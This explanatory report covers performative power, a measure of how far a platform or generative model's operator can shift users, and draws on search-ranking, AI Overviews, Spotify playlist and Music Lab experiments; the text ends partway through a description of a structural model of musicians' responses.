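# Performative power: measuring how far a music, fiction or image generator can shift its audience

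## What is performative power?

Performative power measures how much the operator of an algorithm can change the people who use it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed it in *Performative Power* (2022) for digital platforms such as video services, where the usual economic measures of market power fit badly. In principle, it can also describe a creative generator, meaning an AI model that produces songs, stories or images.

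Performative power is how far a company could move its users, on average, with the most effective change open to it. Suppose a company's music generator produces guitar pop whenever a listener doesn't name a style, and the company changes this default to slow piano music. Some listeners will start typing in a style and carry on as before. Others will take what they get, and some of those may also play more piano music elsewhere. The average shift caused by this change equals the company's performative power only if no other change open to the company would have moved listeners further.

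Nobody seems to have applied the definition of performative power to a creative generator yet, so doing so extends the published work. *Digital Platforms, Power and Work*, an overview from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where Hardt and Mendler-Dünner work, lists follow-up studies on search results, targeted advertising and language-model platforms as gatekeepers under EU law, but none on music, fiction or images.

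### Predictions that change their own data

Ordinary supervised learning trains a model on past examples to predict an outcome, assuming that the source of the examples stays the same whatever the model predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. In its example, a bank judges a loan applicant to be risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and the applicant riskier still. They call a prediction performative when deploying the model changes the data it later faces, and they count recommendations among the common cases because recommendations shape preferences and therefore consumption.

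The framework centers on the distribution map, written $D(\theta)$, which takes a model with parameters $\theta$ and returns the distribution of data that results from deploying it. In one toy case, a person has an outcome of either 0 or 1, and the chance of a 1 depends partly on the score the model gives. With illustrative numbers in the formula, a score of 0.5 gives a 70% chance of a 1, while a score of 0.9 for the same person gives a 74% chance. The higher score alone adds four percentage points. If the model had no influence, the chance would be 70% under either score and the map would be constant. For the music generator, the input would be the model with its default style, and the output would be the distribution of what listeners play.

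Operators do not know this map in advance. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes two ways to obtain one. An operator can deploy several models and record what happens after each deployment, or assume a mathematical form, such as a mixture of bell curves whose centres move with $\theta$. An assumed map is convenient for testing algorithms, but it is not evidence of how real listeners respond.

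The map also has no memory, so deploying the same model at two different times must give the same distribution. This is a strong simplification for music, since a year of listening to slow piano may leave a listener with habits that a week would not. Researchers have since proposed versions with memory, and anyone studying a generator over months would probably need one.

### From the strength of the effect to power

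In their 2023 survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the link with power to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would alter the activity it described, and saw that a monopoly forecast would have a different effect from several competing ones. Today, for example, a navigation service with millions of users can fill a road by announcing that it is clear. Once a competitor takes some of those drivers, the same announcement diverts fewer cars.

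The 2022 proposal is that if power makes predictions performative, the strength of that effect can be used to measure power. The running example is a video platform that sells advertising. The platform can earn more by predicting more accurately what viewers want, and also by moving viewers towards habits that are easier to predict and sell, which Hardt and colleagues call steering. How much it earns from steering depends on how far viewers will move.

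Perdomo and colleagues had already defined a measure of the effect's strength, called sensitivity, which is the most that the distribution of data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters. Sensitivity is useful for proving theorems about retraining, but it is of little use to a regulator who cannot see the parameters. A tiny change in parameters may also affect the audience greatly or not at all. Performative power leaves out the parameters and measures only what happens to people.

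A measured effect does not by itself establish power. Listeners may respond strongly to a new default because they have nowhere else to go or because they like it, and the measured response can be the same size in both cases. The measurement shows that the operator can cause the change, but explaining why listeners respond takes further evidence. Even the causal claim needs care, because listening habits also shift with the season and with other people's hits.

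### Potential outcomes

To isolate the operator's effect, one would compare each listener with how the same listener would have been, at the same time, if the operator had acted differently. Statisticians call the listener's outcomes in these two cases potential outcomes. The idea goes back to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on agricultural field trials, and Donald Rubin popularised it in the 1970s, according to *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025).

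If a listener would play $Y(1)$ hours of piano music in a month under the new default and $Y(0)$ hours under the old one, the effect of the new default on that listener is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. Nobody can observe this difference, because only one of the two months takes place. *Causal Inference* (2025), an overview of the main frameworks, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name that dates from a 1986 paper by the statistician Paul Holland. A larger sample does not remove the problem, but a researcher can estimate the average effect by giving the new default to a random half of the listeners, keeping the old one for the rest, and taking the difference between the two groups' averages.

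### The definition

With potential outcomes in hand, the definition of performative power fits on one line:

$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} E\big[\mathrm{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))\big]$$

$U$ is the set of participants and $|U|$ is their number. The participants may be the audience, but Hardt and colleagues also apply the definition to suppliers, such as creators on a video service who may change the length or description of their videos to suit a new ranking formula. Each participant $u$ has a data point $z(u)$, which records whatever the investigator cares about under the current system, such as the time a viewer spends on one genre. The potential outcome $z_f(u)$ is what the same participant's data would be if the operator took action $f$.

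The function dist gives the distance between the two data points, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. For a single number, the natural choice is the absolute difference. The formula takes the expected value, $E$, because behaviour is partly random. Summing over the participants and dividing by their number gives the average distance for one action. This is similar to the average effect in a medical trial, except that distances ignore the direction of the change. If one listener's value rises by 0.1 and another's falls by 0.1, each contributes 0.1, whereas the two changes would cancel in a plain average of effects.

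The action set $F$ contains the changes that the investigator thinks the operator could make to its system. The supremum, written sup, is the smallest number that no action's average effect exceeds. For a finite list of actions, it is the largest average effect. $P$ is therefore the largest average change that the operator could cause by any action in $F$, so a company that has left its default alone for years can still have a high $P$.

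In an invented example, four people use the music generator, and the company could release update A or update B. Each person's data point is the share of their playing time that goes to piano music.

| Listener | Share now | Share after A | Distance under A | Share after B | Distance under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
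| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Update A moves the listeners by 0.05 on average and update B by 0.10, so $P = 0.10$, or ten percentage points of playing time. This single figure does not show that most of the effect comes from one person and that half of the listeners do not respond to B at all.

The result also depends on the action set. If the company could give each person whichever update moves that person more, the distances would be 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and the average would rise to 0.125. The listeners are the same, but the investigator now counts one more action as available to the company. A value of $P$ therefore means little unless the investigator also states the action set, data point and distance.

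### Why one experiment gives a lower bound

Suppose each of the four listeners represents a quarter of a large audience, and a researcher can run only one randomised experiment. If the researcher tests update A, the groups with and without the update both average 0.45, so the measured effect is zero. If the researcher tests update B, the group with the update averages 0.50 and the group without it averages 0.45, a difference of 0.05. Both results are below the true value of $P$, which is 0.10.

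Part of the shortfall comes from testing only one of many actions. $P$ is at least as large as the average distance under any action in the set, so a researcher who happens to test a weak update gets a low figure. Hardt and colleagues give this argument for treating the causal effect of any one action as a lower bound on $P$.

The rest comes from comparing groups instead of individuals. Under update B, one listener goes up by 0.3 and another goes down by 0.1, so the second change cancels part of the first in the group average. Such cancellation can make the difference between group averages smaller than the average size of the individual changes, but never larger. The researcher cannot compute the individual changes, because that would require both potential outcomes for the same person. An experiment can recover the difference between group averages because that difference does not depend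 on who is paired with whom.

It works somewhat better to compare the whole distributions of the two groups using the earth mover's distance, the least average movement that would turn one distribution into the other. Hardt and colleagues prove in their appendix that this distance cannot exceed the average individual change either, because moving every participant from their old value to their new one is one way to turn the first distribution into the second. In the invented case, the distance is 0.05 for update A and 0.10 for update B, which happens to capture the full individual change. But if two listeners traded places, one going from 0.2 to 0.8 and the other from 0.8 to 0.2, it would miss both changes entirely because the distribution would stay the same.

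All this assumes the true effects are known. In a small sample, two groups differ by chance, so the earth mover's distance between them is above zero even if the update does nothing. A cautious researcher would therefore report the low end of a confidence interval as the bound.

The argument also relies on non-interference, the assumption that one person's outcome does not depend on what other people are shown. $P$ concerns an action that reaches the whole population, but an experiment reaches only part of it. Hardt and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for search advertising, where people do not see each other's clicks. Music is less private, and if listeners send songs to friends in the comparison group, the two groups become more alike and the experiment understates the effect. The experiment can also overstate the effect. A style that appeals because few people have it may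 lose that appeal once everyone gets it, and the experimental figure would then be too high to serve as a lower bound.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a video platform, in which a campaign altered the ranking of at most one in 400 recommendations for the users who received it. Yet their total usage rose by about 2% during the campaign week and their night usage by nearly 15%, and some of the effect on engagement lasted for several weeks. The experiment was not designed to estimate performative power, but it suggests a lower bound on $P$ for this platform of about 2% of average usage if the data point is total usage, and of nearly 15% of average night usage if it is night usage. Non-interference is again the most doubtful assumption, because the recommender itself adapted to the campaign. If what it learned from one group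 affected what it showed the other, the comparison would be off by an unknown amount.

### What the definition leaves out

The formula doesn't use prices, market boundaries or the operator's intentions. A company that switched its default to piano music because piano is cheaper to generate has the same $P$ as one that set out to make people like piano. Older measures of market power need more of this information, and much of it is hard to get for a music generator.

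The Lerner index, which the economist Abba Lerner published in 1934, is the gap between a firm's price and its marginal cost, divided by the price. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. Under perfect competition, price equals marginal cost and the index is zero. The index is undefined for a generator's free tier, because the price is zero. For a paid tier, the index comes out high even if the company has many rivals, because most of the expense lies in building the model and one more song costs little. Elzinga and Mills make this point about software and other industries with heavy initial costs in *The Lerner Index of Monopoly Power*. They also describe a 1995 case in which the US government argued that Kodak sold film at twice its marginal cost, an index of 0.5. The court did not accept that as proof of market power, because Kodak had large expenses that its marginal cost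 left out.

Other measures start from market shares. The best known is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all firms in a market. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which produce an index of 2,600. American agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The result depends on how the market is defined. If three music generators account for 60, 20 and 20 percent of all generated music, the index for that market is 4,400. If the market is all recorded music, the largest of them might hold 1 percent and add a single point. Hardt and colleagues also object that a count of accounts includes many people who hardly use the platform, because opening an account is easy and usually free.

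An investigator measuring performative power can overlook a competitor and still get roughly the right answer. Listeners who dislike the new default can switch to that competitor and keep playing what they played before, which reduces the measured change. This works only if the data for each listener covers what they play everywhere, because in the generator's own logs, a listener who leaves looks the same as one whose listening has changed completely.

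This flexibility means the investigator has to choose the participants, the data point, the distance and the action set, and Hardt and colleagues leave open how best to choose them for a given market. A company that wants a low figure can argue for a short list of mild actions, and a critic can add drastic ones that the company would never take. Two agencies that agree on a market's boundaries will compute the same concentration index, but they could easily get different values of $P$ for the same generator.

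Hardt and colleagues describe performative power as a way to flag situations that deserve a closer look, and they say that showing harm requires further arguments. The formula gives the same distance whether a listener is delighted to have discovered piano music or has given up looking for the guitar songs.

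## How has it been measured on search engines?

Search engines suit this kind of measurement because the operator can easily reorder a page of results, and clicks show immediately how people respond. Researchers had also spent years studying how position affects clicks before anyone defined performative power. Hardt and colleagues introduced the discrete display design, which turns findings from such studies into lower bounds on $P$.

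### The discrete display design

In the simplest case, a page has two slots, and viewers are more likely to notice the first. The platform's algorithm scores every item for each viewer and shows the two highest-scoring items in order. The operator acts by changing the scores. Hardt and colleagues let the action set contain every change up to the largest gap between any viewer's top two scores, so it includes swapping the top two items for every viewer at once.

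The causal effect of position, written $\beta$, measures how much the swap affects viewers' choice of the item that normally comes first. It is the absolute difference between the share of viewers who choose that item in the first slot and the share who choose it in the second. As a hypothetical example, if 30% of viewers play a video in the first slot and 20% would play it in the second, $\beta$ is 0.10.

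The theorem states that $P \geq \beta$. Each viewer's data point is a list of probabilities, one for each item and one for choosing nothing, and the distance between two lists is the sum of the absolute changes. The proof has three steps:

1. $P$ is at least the average distance that the swap causes, because the swap is in the action set.
2. Each viewer's distance is at least the change in the probability of choosing the top item, because the distance counts that change along with all the others.
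3. The average size of the individual changes is at least the size of the average change, which is $\beta$.

Hardt and colleagues use $\beta$ as the lower bound on $P$, but with this distance the bound can be raised to $2\beta$, or 0.20 in the example. The probabilities add up to one, so any probability the top item loses goes to another item or to choosing nothing, and the distance includes both the loss and the gain.

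The theorem also assumes non-interference, which here means that if two scoring rules show a viewer the same items in the same order, the viewer makes the same choices under both, whatever other people see.

### Search advertising

Hardt and colleagues apply the theorem to a result from *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators* (Narayanan and Kalyanam, 2015). Google sells advertising slots by auction, so the ads at the top differ from those below in more than position. For example, a firm may bid more for a keyword when it expects more clicks. Simply comparing click rates between slots would mix these differences with the effect of position.

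Narayanan and Kalyanam dealt with this with a regression discontinuity, which compares advertisements that narrowly won the top slot with those that narrowly missed it. The two groups should be alike in everything but position. The method requires competing advertisers' auction scores, which firms normally cannot see. According to Stanford's business school, the data came from four firms that kept separate advertising strategies for a time after coming under common ownership.

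Advertisements got 0.0048 more clicks per showing in the top slot than in the second, where the average click rate was 0.02326. That is an increase of about 21%. If each search counts as one viewer, the theorem gives $P \geq 0.0048$.

The bound looks tiny because most people ignore the advertisements wherever they appear, but an advertiser would care about a gain of 21%. The estimate comes from four related firms and close auctions, so the average for all of Google's advertising could be higher or lower.

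### The Powermeter experiment

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment to measure performative power directly. They built Powermeter, a Chrome extension that rearranges search results on the user's screen. This let them imitate changes to Google's algorithm without Google's cooperation.

Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page, applied a randomly chosen arrangement and showed the page again. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for people to notice. Participants who reloaded the page or repeated a search got the same arrangement. The extension could hide or reorder items but never added any, and it recorded where people clicked but not what they searched for. The researchers discarded each person's first four days of data, when knowing about the study was most likely to affect behaviour.

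The experiment left the results page unchanged for some Google searches, as a control. For others, it swapped two of the top three results, hid the shopping boxes (panels that show products for sale), or hid both the shopping boxes and the advertisements at the top. For a final group, it hid both and swapped the first two results. The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024 with 85 participants and produced 45,625 usable clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

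Moving Google's first result down one place cut its click rate from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places cut the rate by 27 percentage points, to about 16%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write these changes as negative numbers, but a lower bound on $P$ uses their absolute size, as does the proof in their appendix. If the data point records whether a search leads to a click on the result that Google ranks first, the larger effect gives $P \geq 0.27$.

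Relevance still affected clicks. In every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks on average, but Google's own first choice got more clicks in that position than the results that replaced it.

| Change to the Google page | Searches compared | Share of the result's clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| First result down one place | All | 44% |
| First result down two places | All | About 63% |
| Second result down one place | All | 39% |
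| Shopping box added | Those with a shopping box | 23% |
| Box and advertisements added | Those with a shopping box | 44% |
| Box added, first result down one place | Those with a shopping box | 53% |
| Box and advertisements added, first result down one place | Those with a shopping box | 66% |

Powermeter could not add elements to a page, so for the last four rows the researchers used the page with the elements hidden as the baseline and treated the ordinary page as the result of adding them. When the shopping box and advertisements were added and the first result was also moved down, that result lost 66% of its clicks, a fall of 25 percentage points. Only 3.2% of events, fewer than 2,000 across all the arrangements, came from searches with a shopping box, so the 66% is based on much less data than the 44% for a simple swap.

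The evidence on Bing is weaker still. The researchers tested only swapping the first two results, and they had only about 600 searches. The effect looked larger than on Google, but that is too few searches to conclude that Bing has more power over its users' clicks.

### The Google Shopping case

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues chose these arrangements because of an antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had demoted rival services in the ordinary results, often by several places, while showing its own in prominent boxes. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

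Powermeter tested milder versions of that conduct. The Commission's decision reports an effect of similar size in the United Kingdom for a drop of two places, which is some evidence that Powermeter's participants were not unusual. An experiment on Bing, also part of the Commission's investigation, ended after a week because users reacted to the poorer results. Powermeter kept its changes small partly to avoid such a reaction.

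Lost clicks on Google matter to a rival only in proportion to how many of its visitors come from Google. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate this with a rival that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, close to the highest figure in the Commission's decision. They assume that 70% of those visitors arrive while the site is among the top two results. They then take the 66% loss for the first place and reduce it by a fifth, to about 53%, to allow for a weaker effect in the second. Multiplying the three gives

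$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.53 \approx 0.30,$$

so Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic. By the same calculation, a site that got only a tenth of its visitors from Google would lose less than 4%. The 70% and the reduction by a fifth are assumptions, so the 30% illustrates the method and is not an estimate for any real company.

### Removing Google's AI Overviews

Powermeter rearranged links to pages that other people had written. Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that answer a search and usually appear above the links. Because Google generates this text itself, evidence about AI Overviews is more relevant to creative generators than evidence about rearranged links.

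*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. The paper compares different searches and makes no causal claim. Google may show overviews mainly for questions that would have led to fewer clicks anyway.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect with a randomised experiment on 1,065 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They followed each person for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. A browser extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them. For another 374, it removed every AI overview and moved the remaining results up. In both groups, more than 95% noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

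PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports figures from the paper's June 2026 revision, which covers 68,089 searches by these two groups. About 41% of searches triggered an overview. On those searches, people clicked unpaid links to outside websites 0.37 times per search when they saw the overview and 0.62 times when the extension removed it. Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%. The share of searches without such a click was 73% with the overview and 54% without it. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no overview, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. The overviews did not measurably change the number of clicks on advertisements.

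The April draft also shows that simply comparing searches with and without an overview would have given nearly the right answer, though nobody could have known that without the experiment. People who used Google as normal averaged 0.38 outside clicks on searches with an overview and 0.63 on other searches, a difference of 0.25. When the extension hid the overviews, the first figure rose to 0.61, an increase of 0.23.

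Agarwal and Sen do not calculate performative power, but their results imply lower bounds on it if Google's action set includes removing the overviews. For searches that trigger an overview, $P$ is at least 0.25 outside clicks per search. The bound falls to about 0.10 when averaged over all searches, because most are unaffected. If the formula's participants are people instead of searches, the April draft gives a bound of about 7.6 clicks per person over two weeks, counting only searches that trigger an overview. People who saw the overviews made about 16 clicks on such searches.

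These figures compare search pages with and without a generated summary. They do not show how far Google could move readers by changing what the summaries contain, which would be a more informative test for a company that generates stories or songs. Removing a summary also moves the links below it up the page, so some of the effect may come from the space the summary occupied. Consistent with this, clicks to outside sites rose by 88% when the extension removed a summary from the top of the page and did not change when it removed one from lower down. But Google chooses where each summary goes, so the two sets of searches may also differ in other ways.

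The extension sent the remaining 295 participants to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. They made even fewer outside clicks, 0.36 per search compared with 0.53 for people using normal Google. However, many of them left the study or found a way around the extension, so this difference may partly reflect who stayed.

### How many people does a test need?

Small effects are much harder to find than large ones. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test of whether predictions change outcomes at all, called Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB). The investigator assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, records whether the outcome is 0 or 1, and checks whether the two groups' outcomes differ by more than chance would explain. The coin toss is essential because a working model gives different predictions to people who already differ, so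 their outcomes would differ even if the predictions had no influence.

Let $\alpha_0$ be the chance of an outcome of 1 after a prediction of 0, $\alpha_1$ the chance after a prediction of 1, and $\bar{\alpha}$ the average of the two. For a standard chi-squared test at the 5% significance level, the researchers' estimate of the minimum number of cases in each group simplifies to

$$N = 3.841 \times \frac{2\bar{\alpha}(1-\bar{\alpha})}{(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)^2}.$$

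The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two chances, so halving a small difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. It gives about 48 searches per group for Powermeter's fall from 43% to 24%, and about 8,300 for the advertising effect, with click rates of 2.326% and 2.806%. Tests of these sizes would miss a real effect about half the time, because the formula puts the expected result exactly at the threshold for significance. Finding the effect 80% of the time takes about twice as many cases, or roughly 100 and 17,000 per group.

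Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "region of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect reliably with a given number of cases. They illustrate this with data from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had randomly placed some recommendations on the left, centre or right of the page. Placement affected clicks in the full menswear data, but because clicks were very rare and the effect was tiny, the test found it in only 9% of random samples of 10,000 recommendations and 52% of samples of 100,000. They found no effect in the womenswear data, but that does not prove there was none.

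A negative result can mislead even with a huge sample, because the test compares overall rates and opposite changes in different people can cancel. The test also needs outcomes that have already happened, which is easy with clicks and harder with anything that takes months. A positive result shows only that some effect exists, and an investigator with millions of searches could detect one far too small to matter.

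### What a click effect shows about power

All of these search studies found that the layout of a results page changes what people click. The size of the effect is less certain. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited 85 volunteers they could reach personally or by email, and even tens of thousands of clicks cannot show how typical those volunteers are. Agarwal and Sen had a larger and more varied group, but everyone in it used Chrome on a desktop computer and took part in paid online research.

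Powermeter's figure of 0.27 is good evidence of how far Google could shift these participants' clicks at short notice, but because the experiment was short, the figure may be too high as a lower bound on the shift Google could sustain. Participants might see a rearranged page on one search and a normal page on the next, so they had little reason to stop trusting the top result. If Google demoted its best result on every search for a year, people might learn to look further down or switch to another search engine.

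A click can also matter much more to the website than to the person searching. Someone who opens the second result instead of the first may learn the same thing, but the first website loses a visitor. Google had a large effect on which websites received visitors. In the AI Overviews experiment, though, people rated their satisfaction with Google and the quality of the information about the same with and without the overviews. Their trust in AI-generated information did not differ measurably after two weeks either.

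Attitudes may take longer to change, and the change may persist. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of the social network X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions towards more conservative positions. Switching them the other way had little effect on their views. According to Nature Asia, the algorithmic feed also led people to follow more conservative activists, and those who left it largely kept following those accounts.

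This matters because performative power is defined by change from the current state. An experiment that switched off X's algorithmic feed for people already using it would find almost no change in their opinions, so it would give a lower bound near zero even if the feed had shaped those opinions.

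## How much do music platforms steer listeners and musicians?

Economists and sociologists have measured how playlists, charts and recommendations change what people play, but not with performative power in mind. Some of their results can still serve as lower bounds on $P$, each for a particular population, action and outcome.

### Adding a song to a Spotify playlist

In 2017, Spotify owned the 25 most popular playlists on its service, although anyone can make one. Its editors chose the songs for the largest, Today's Top Hits, which had 18.5 million followers.

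Aguiar and Waldfogel (2020), in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, estimated how many plays a song gains from being on such a list. Comparing listed songs with unlisted ones would exaggerate the gain, because editors pick songs they expect to do well. Aguiar and Waldfogel instead looked for sudden jumps in a song's plays when a big list added it. They assumed that a song's popularity otherwise changes smoothly, so any such jump must come from the list. For example, when Spotify added Kane Brown's "What Ifs" to Today's Top Hits in October 2017, the song's daily plays in the United States rose by about 100,000. They fell by about as much when Spotify removed it four weeks later.

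The estimate of the typical jump uses daily figures for the 200 most-played songs in each of 26 countries. It compares plays on the last full day before a song joined the playlist with plays on the first full day after, and does the same for removals. The two effects average about 260,000 plays a day worldwide. Songs stayed on the playlist for about 74 days, so a place on it added 19.4 million plays, almost a quarter of the total for a typical song there.

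If the participants are the list's followers and each one's data point is their number of daily plays of the song, this gives $P \geq 0.014$, or about one extra play per follower over the song's time on the list. For ¡Viva Latino!, a smaller list, the figure is 0.031. Both figures assume that all the extra plays come from followers.

As with search advertising, a tiny effect per person can matter a great deal to the supplier. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the population it is averaged over. The 19.4 million plays come to about half a play per song when spread over the more than 35 million songs in Spotify's catalogue.

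The bound covers only one added song, but Spotify could replace the whole list. If each of 50 new songs had the same effect, followers would play them about 0.7 times a day in total. This estimate simply multiplies the effect of one song by 50, and a list full of unfamiliar songs might drive followers away.

Songs were already gaining plays before Spotify added them, so part of the estimated jump may be ordinary growth, although the comparison spans only three days. The estimate from removals is about 18% smaller than the one from additions.

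The Global Top 50 allows a cleaner test because Spotify fills it automatically, without an editor, using the most-played songs from a day or two earlier. A regression discontinuity therefore works here, as it did for search advertisements. Plays normally fall by about 2% from one rank to the next, but they fell by about 6% between the 50th and 51st songs. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate the effect of making the list at 4.7% of a song's daily plays.

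### Promoting new songs

Spotify's New Music Friday gives each country its own weekly playlist of 50 new songs. Most are added on the day of release, so they have no earlier record to compare with. Aguiar and Waldfogel instead compared the same song in countries where it had different ranks. Across all songs, those ranked first were over 80 percentage points more likely to reach a country's top 200 than those ranked 50th. Comparing each song only with itself across countries reduced the gap to just under 50 points, so much of the raw difference came from editors recognising likely hits. The effect was about 18 points at rank 10 and 4 points at rank 20.

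This comparison could still mislead if editors rank a song higher in countries where people will like it more. But Aguiar and Waldfogel got nearly the same results when they kept only countries with similar tastes or left out domestic songs. They also made an estimate based on country size, because large countries produce more music of their own, which pushes foreign songs down the list for reasons unrelated to their appeal. This estimate was similar but less precise.

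A song stays on New Music Friday for a week, but the effect was still visible 100 days later. Some listeners may have kept playing a song they had discovered there, and others may have found it through the charts. Either way, this is a lasting change in consumption, but it does not show a change in taste, since a person can add one song to their routine and respond to every other song as before.

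### The Music Lab experiments

Listeners also take cues from one another. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website called Music Lab to measure this influence. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by bands that almost nobody knew. Visitors could play a song, rate it and download it for free.

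The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 each, where people also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, so each world developed its own download history for the same songs.

In their first experiment, each visitor saw the songs in a random order. In the second, the worlds listed songs by popularity, which made the cue much stronger. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly and those it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

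Inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second experiment. This comparison is less reliable than those within each experiment, because the experiments ran one after the other and drew different visitors. About 36% of participants were female in the first experiment and 74% in the second.

The cues had little effect on how much people downloaded. Visitors averaged 1.2 downloads with counts and 1.1 without in the first experiment, and 1.4 with counts and 1.5 without in the second. If the data point is the number of downloads, the experiments give a lower bound on performative power close to zero. If it is which songs a person downloads, the bound must be above zero, but Salganik and colleagues measured inequality across songs, and the average change per person can't be calculated from that.

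### Does false popularity last?

A platform could also display false counts. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested this with 12,207 participants by inverting the songs' popularity, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not last across the market as a whole.

In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed the Music Lab data and found that the mismatch between quality and popularity had shrunk during the trials and still seemed to be shrinking when they ended. He argues that an inferior song can keep its lead only if the next person's chance of choosing it is at least as high as its share so far. Suppose 15% of people would choose a song unprompted, but 95% of the first visitors happened to choose it.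 If the next visitors end up halfway between their own preference and the crowd's, 55% of them will choose it. If this second group is as large as the first, the song's overall share falls to 75%, and 45% of the visitors after that will choose it.

In a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, van de Rijt found that the better option eventually took the lead in every trial. But his argument applies where people can still easily find less popular options. A streaming service controls what listeners come across, so it can keep a song in front of them after the original false signal would have worn off.

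### Which way does social influence bias an estimate?

If people copy one another, non-interference fails. A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how far this can bias an experiment. Let listener $i$ play a song $y_i$ times a week, where

$$y_i = a + bT_i + c\bar{y}.$$

Here $T_i$ is 1 if the platform promotes the song to that listener and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{y}$ is the average number of plays across all listeners, which everyone can see on a chart. The number $a$ is how many times a listener would play the song without promotion or a chart, $b$ is the direct effect of promotion, and $c$ is the strength of imitation, which is below 1.

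Average plays settle at $(a+b)/(1-c)$ if the platform promotes the song to everyone, and at $a/(1-c)$ if it promotes the song to nobody. The full effect is the difference, $b/(1-c)$, which is 0.2 plays a week when $b = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$.

Suppose the platform promotes the song to a random half of listeners. Both halves see the same chart, so $c\bar{y}$ is the same for both and cancels when the researcher subtracts one half's average from the other's. The difference is $b$, or 0.1, which is half of the full effect. Imitation therefore makes the experiment understate the platform's influence, but its result is still a valid lower bound.

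If listeners avoid whatever is popular, $c$ is negative and the bias reverses. With $c = -0.5$, the full effect is about 0.067, but the experimental estimate is still 0.1, so it is not a lower bound. The Music Lab results suggest that visitors tended more to imitate others than to avoid popular songs.

The model also helps reconcile the playlist results with van de Rijt's. When $c$ is between 0 and 1, the effect of a single push fades, as in his example with $c = 0.5$, but a continuing promotion has a lasting effect, which imitation enlarges.

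Separate worlds solve the problem by giving each group its own chart. If everyone in one world receives the promotion and nobody in another does, the expected difference between them is $b/(1-c)$, the full effect. But eight worlds of 700 people provide only eight observations of a market, and such markets differed considerably by chance in Music Lab, so an experimenter would need many worlds to estimate an average effect precisely. Real listeners also talk to people outside their own group, so the groups would not be fully separate.

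Countries are a rough substitute, since each has its own charts and its own New Music Friday list. But if Canadian listeners follow American hits, comparing the two countries will understate the effect of a high rank. The estimate for Today's Top Hits has no comparison group to contaminate, because it compares the same market before and after a change that reached all the list's followers. However, it covers only the first few days, before most imitation could take place.

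Comparisons between songs can instead overstate the effect of promotion, because songs compete for listening time. Suppose two songs each have 100 plays, and promoting one moves ten plays to it from the other. The totals become 110 and 90, a difference of 20, although the promoted song gained only ten. This could inflate the estimate for the Global Top 50, but probably not by much, since the lost plays would be spread over many songs besides the 51st.

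### How musicians respond

Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that first place on Spotify's American New Music Friday list brings a song about 14 million extra plays, or $55,000 in payments from Spotify. Spotify's choice of songs also affects whole groups of labels. According to Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen in *Platform Power Struggle*, independent labels' share of Spotify's new-music promotion rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020. They say this helps explain a reported fall in the major labels' share of royalties.

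If musicians expect a platform to favour certain songs, they may also make different music. Schnidman (2026), in *Playing to the Algorithm*, studies this with a structural model, which represents the decisions of listeners and record companies as equations and then predicts what would happen under other rules. The model has three steps:

1. A company receives a finished song and releases it if the expected revenue covers the cost.
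2. Spotify's recommender shows the song to some listeners, with a probability that depends on features such as length and tempo.
3. Each listener plays the song for long enough to earn a royalty, skips it or leaves.

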